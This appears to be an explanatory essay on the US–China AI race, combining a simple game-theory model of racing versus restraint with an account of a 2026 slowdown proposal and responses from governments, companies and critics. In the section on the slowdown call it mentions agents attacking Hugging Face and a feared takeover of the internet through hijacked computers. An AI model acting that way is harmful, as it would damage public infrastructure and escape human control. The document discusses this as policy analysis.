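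Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made an argument but did not measure how officials respond to talk of a race. A simple game shows when their warning would apply.

### A two-player example

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both with a payoff of −100. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone gets 100 and the other gets 0, while two countries that make the same choice get 50 each.

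A country that races alone gets 100 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, so its average payoff is 100 − 200p. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| What the two countries do | Your average payoff | If p = 0.1 | If p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| You race, your rival holds back | 100 − 200p | 80 | 20 |
| You hold back, your rival races | −100p | −10 | −40 |
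| Both race | 50 − 150p | 35 | −10 |

Racing against a cautious rival is the better choice only if 100 − 200p is more than 50, which means p must be below 0.25. If the rival races, racing is better for any p below 1, because holding back gives up the prize without removing the danger.

When p is below 0.25, racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. Yet if both countries race, both end up worse off than if they had held back. When p is 0.1, for example, each gets 35 instead of 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone doesn't solve it, because a country still gains by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back. An agreement would need a penalty for cheating, worth more than 30 in this case.

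Above 0.25, mutual restraint is stable if each side trusts the other, but so is mutual racing. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back gains 200p − 50 if the rival does the same and loses 50 − 50p if it races, so it is the better choice when

q > (1 − p) ÷ 3p

At p = 0.4, slowing down is a country's better choice only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will slow down too. Inspections could provide that confidence. But if a belligerent speech lowers it from 60% to 40%, racing becomes the better choice, even though the prize and the danger haven't changed. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that race talk could have this effect.

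The example assumes that both countries know p and agree on it, and that they choose once, at the same time, whether to race. It also assumes that two racers create no more danger than one. If each racer instead creates its own independent risk, two racers cause a catastrophe with probability 2p − p². Racing against a rival that races is then the better choice only when p is below 1/3. Above that, a country does better by holding back even if its rival races, because the danger it would add outweighs the prize.

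How bad it is to lose the race also matters. Suppose second place means permanent domination by the winner and is as bad as the catastrophe. With one fixed risk p, the threshold stays at 0.25, but at p = 0.4 each country needs to be 75% sure that its rival will hold back, instead of 50%. A story that describes defeat as the end of freedom can therefore make restraint harder even if it contains no claim about whether AI is safe.

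### The call for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used both premises in one proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless" (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down now: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

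Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but more slowly. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now hoped that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

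The plan also included keeping an American lead. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that Amodei called a Chinese lead a grave danger and wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He nevertheless thought that some agreements with China were possible. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three, in order of difficulty:

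- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- testing of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body
- a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement

Amodei argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress "gives up relatively little strategic advantage", and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with a deterrent. A limit on AI would be harder to verify, though, because inspectors could count missiles, while a better training method may exist only as code.

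### Support and dissent in the industry

Amodei's rivals responded quickly. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give evaluators the same access and welcomed federal safety rules. He had also told *Fortune* that Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Among employees of AI laboratories, 1,134 had signed the July letter asking the government to build the means to pace development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

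In the two-player example, companies can sincerely prefer a joint slowdown and still race until they trust one another. That would explain why the executives supported a slowdown in public but mostly made their plans conditional on coordination. An executive who wanted credit for caution without giving anything up could act the same way, so we can't infer their motives from public support alone.

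Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown. Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies racing to build AI and would probably lose sales if they slowed down. The investor David Sacks, who has shaped much of the administration's AI policy, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to be careful. He added that they had a selfish reason to slow down, because they could face huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

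A company can delay its own model, as Sacks said, but if its competitors carry on, the danger remains and the company falls behind. That is why Amodei wanted common rules. Such rules are easier to arrange within one country than between two. Congress can require every American company to slow down and fine those that cheat, but no one can enforce a similar rule on both the United States and China.

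### Trump's answer

Trump rejected the call the day after Amodei published it. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. He said guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising things that won't happen. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). In a phone call that Huang played to a conference audience, Trump called the warnings a hoax.

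Trump accepted the story's first premise and rejected the second. In the example, this makes the prize large and p close to 0, so racing follows. He and Amodei both want to stay ahead of China, and they disagree mainly about the danger. A campaigner who tries to persuade Trump by describing the power of superintelligence more vividly may only strengthen his case for speed.

Vance was more cautious, saying that the administration was concerned and wanted to regulate "smartly", but that companies begging for regulation felt like a Trojan horse. Garekar recounts that in June the administration also banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control laws because there were no federal AI safety laws. The White House was therefore willing to delay a product over a specific security risk, but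 not to slow the whole field.

### China's answer

China's foreign ministry said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". The Next Web's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) points out that the ministry treated one executive's personal blog post as White House policy.

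The most substantial Chinese objection was that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei accepted the need to work with China but was openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked Castillo and Chan what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

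We can see why the restrictions matter by changing the two-player example, in which mutual restraint left the countries equal, with 50 each. Suppose restraint instead preserves an American lead, so the United States gets 70 and China gets 30. Racing against a cautious America is then better for China whenever 100 − 200p is more than 30, so China's threshold for p rises from 0.25 to 0.35. The threshold for the United States falls to 0.15. If the danger is between 0.15 and 0.35, the United States does better under the agreement, but China does better by racing.

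Amodei combined the two because American companies can slow down together without being overtaken if chip restrictions keep China well behind. The restrictions therefore make the second step of his plan easier, but they make the third harder.

Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute made a point similar to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's. According to The Next Web, he said that AI companies become "strategic infrastructure" once people believe that AI will decide a nation's safety and the fate of civilisation. Governments are reluctant to let a rival country's inspectors into such infrastructure.

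China had not necessarily dismissed the danger. The head of its Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. The analyst Paul Triolo told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of the most advanced models, although the two governments had yet to agree on basics such as which models to test and how. Official statements may also be a poor guide to what a government would accept in private, because they show what it wants others to hear.

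### From the summit to December

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said the technology must develop under human control. A channel for incidents is a much smaller step than a speed limit and doesn't slow anyone down, but it could help each side judge whether the other is being careful, without requiring either to give up its position.

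At home, Trump chose voluntary rules. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". The same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", using the popular story's most dramatic term to celebrate the technology as a prize.

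By November, the two governments were discussing both safety and competition. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the planned dialogue would cover how to test models before release and keep human judgement in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

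METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before made Amodei's position harder to defend. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and accused it of using its reputation for safety to gain money and power.

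*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and that the Future of Life Institute promoted it and its co-founders Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed it. Other signatories included MIRI's Nate Soares, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. People who disagree about whether to race could still distrust the same company's stated reasons for racing.

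The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and that the company had earlier that year dropped promises to pause unsafe development. Aguirre wanted Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to press for a law that makes its competitors stop too. The second demand partly answers the objection to stopping alone, but Anthropic would have to stop before knowing whether Congress would pass the law.

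Amodei (2026) replied to such critics on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, without conceding their main point. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also argued that a leading company can move others towards better safety practices, but admitted that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

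This time Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Amodei proposed that a law covering every company require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

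The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer absurdly small. In September he had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of the longer waits, at 60 to 90 days each, would add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September.

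Even these totals are upper limits, because a company can prepare data, write code or run experiments with an older model while it waits. The 14-day rule is more useful for showing that a company can bind itself than for gaining time. It also shows the influence of the first premise, since a company that fears losing its lead will offer only as much delay as it thinks it can accept without falling behind.

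### The best case for each side

A good argument for racing can accept that AI is dangerous. If somebody will build superintelligence anyway, it is better for a careful country to build it first, with enough time to make it safe. Promises to hold back are hard to check, because a government could hide research on algorithms in an ordinary-looking data centre. A mistake about a rival could also be irreversible. And if AI can cure diseases, each year of delay means deaths that could have been prevented.

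The case for racing depends on having a real lead and being willing to use it for safety work. Castillo and Chan report that Chinese models were already as capable as American ones by some measures. American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models, a charge that China rejected. If followers can copy the leader, racing moves everyone forward without widening the gap. A leader that won't give up any of its lead for safety work is no safer than one with no lead.

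The best case for restraint starts with the point that a country gains nothing by building a superintelligence it can't control, so the race may have no winner. If countries slow down together, the same one may still lead, but its lead matters less. In the earlier illustration, a three-month lead was worth a factor of eight when software doubled every month, but only 1.2 when it doubled every year. Governments could begin with measures that require little of them, such as sharing incident reports, and ask for more as trust grows.

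Restraint fails if one side secretly carries on, and each side has more to gain from cheating when its rivals slow down. Restraint also achieves little if developers don't use the extra time to make AI safer. Inspectors can find large data centres and count chips, so a limit on computing power is easier to check than a ban on new ideas. But a breakthrough in algorithms could let a country do more with the chips it is allowed.

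Few pollsters have asked people to make this choice. The Fox News poll of December 2025 comes closest, and a large majority in it chose careful development over staying ahead of China. This suggests the race argument had persuaded far fewer voters than its prominence in Washington implied. But the pollsters did not say whether China would be careful too, and in the two-player example the best choice can depend entirely on that.
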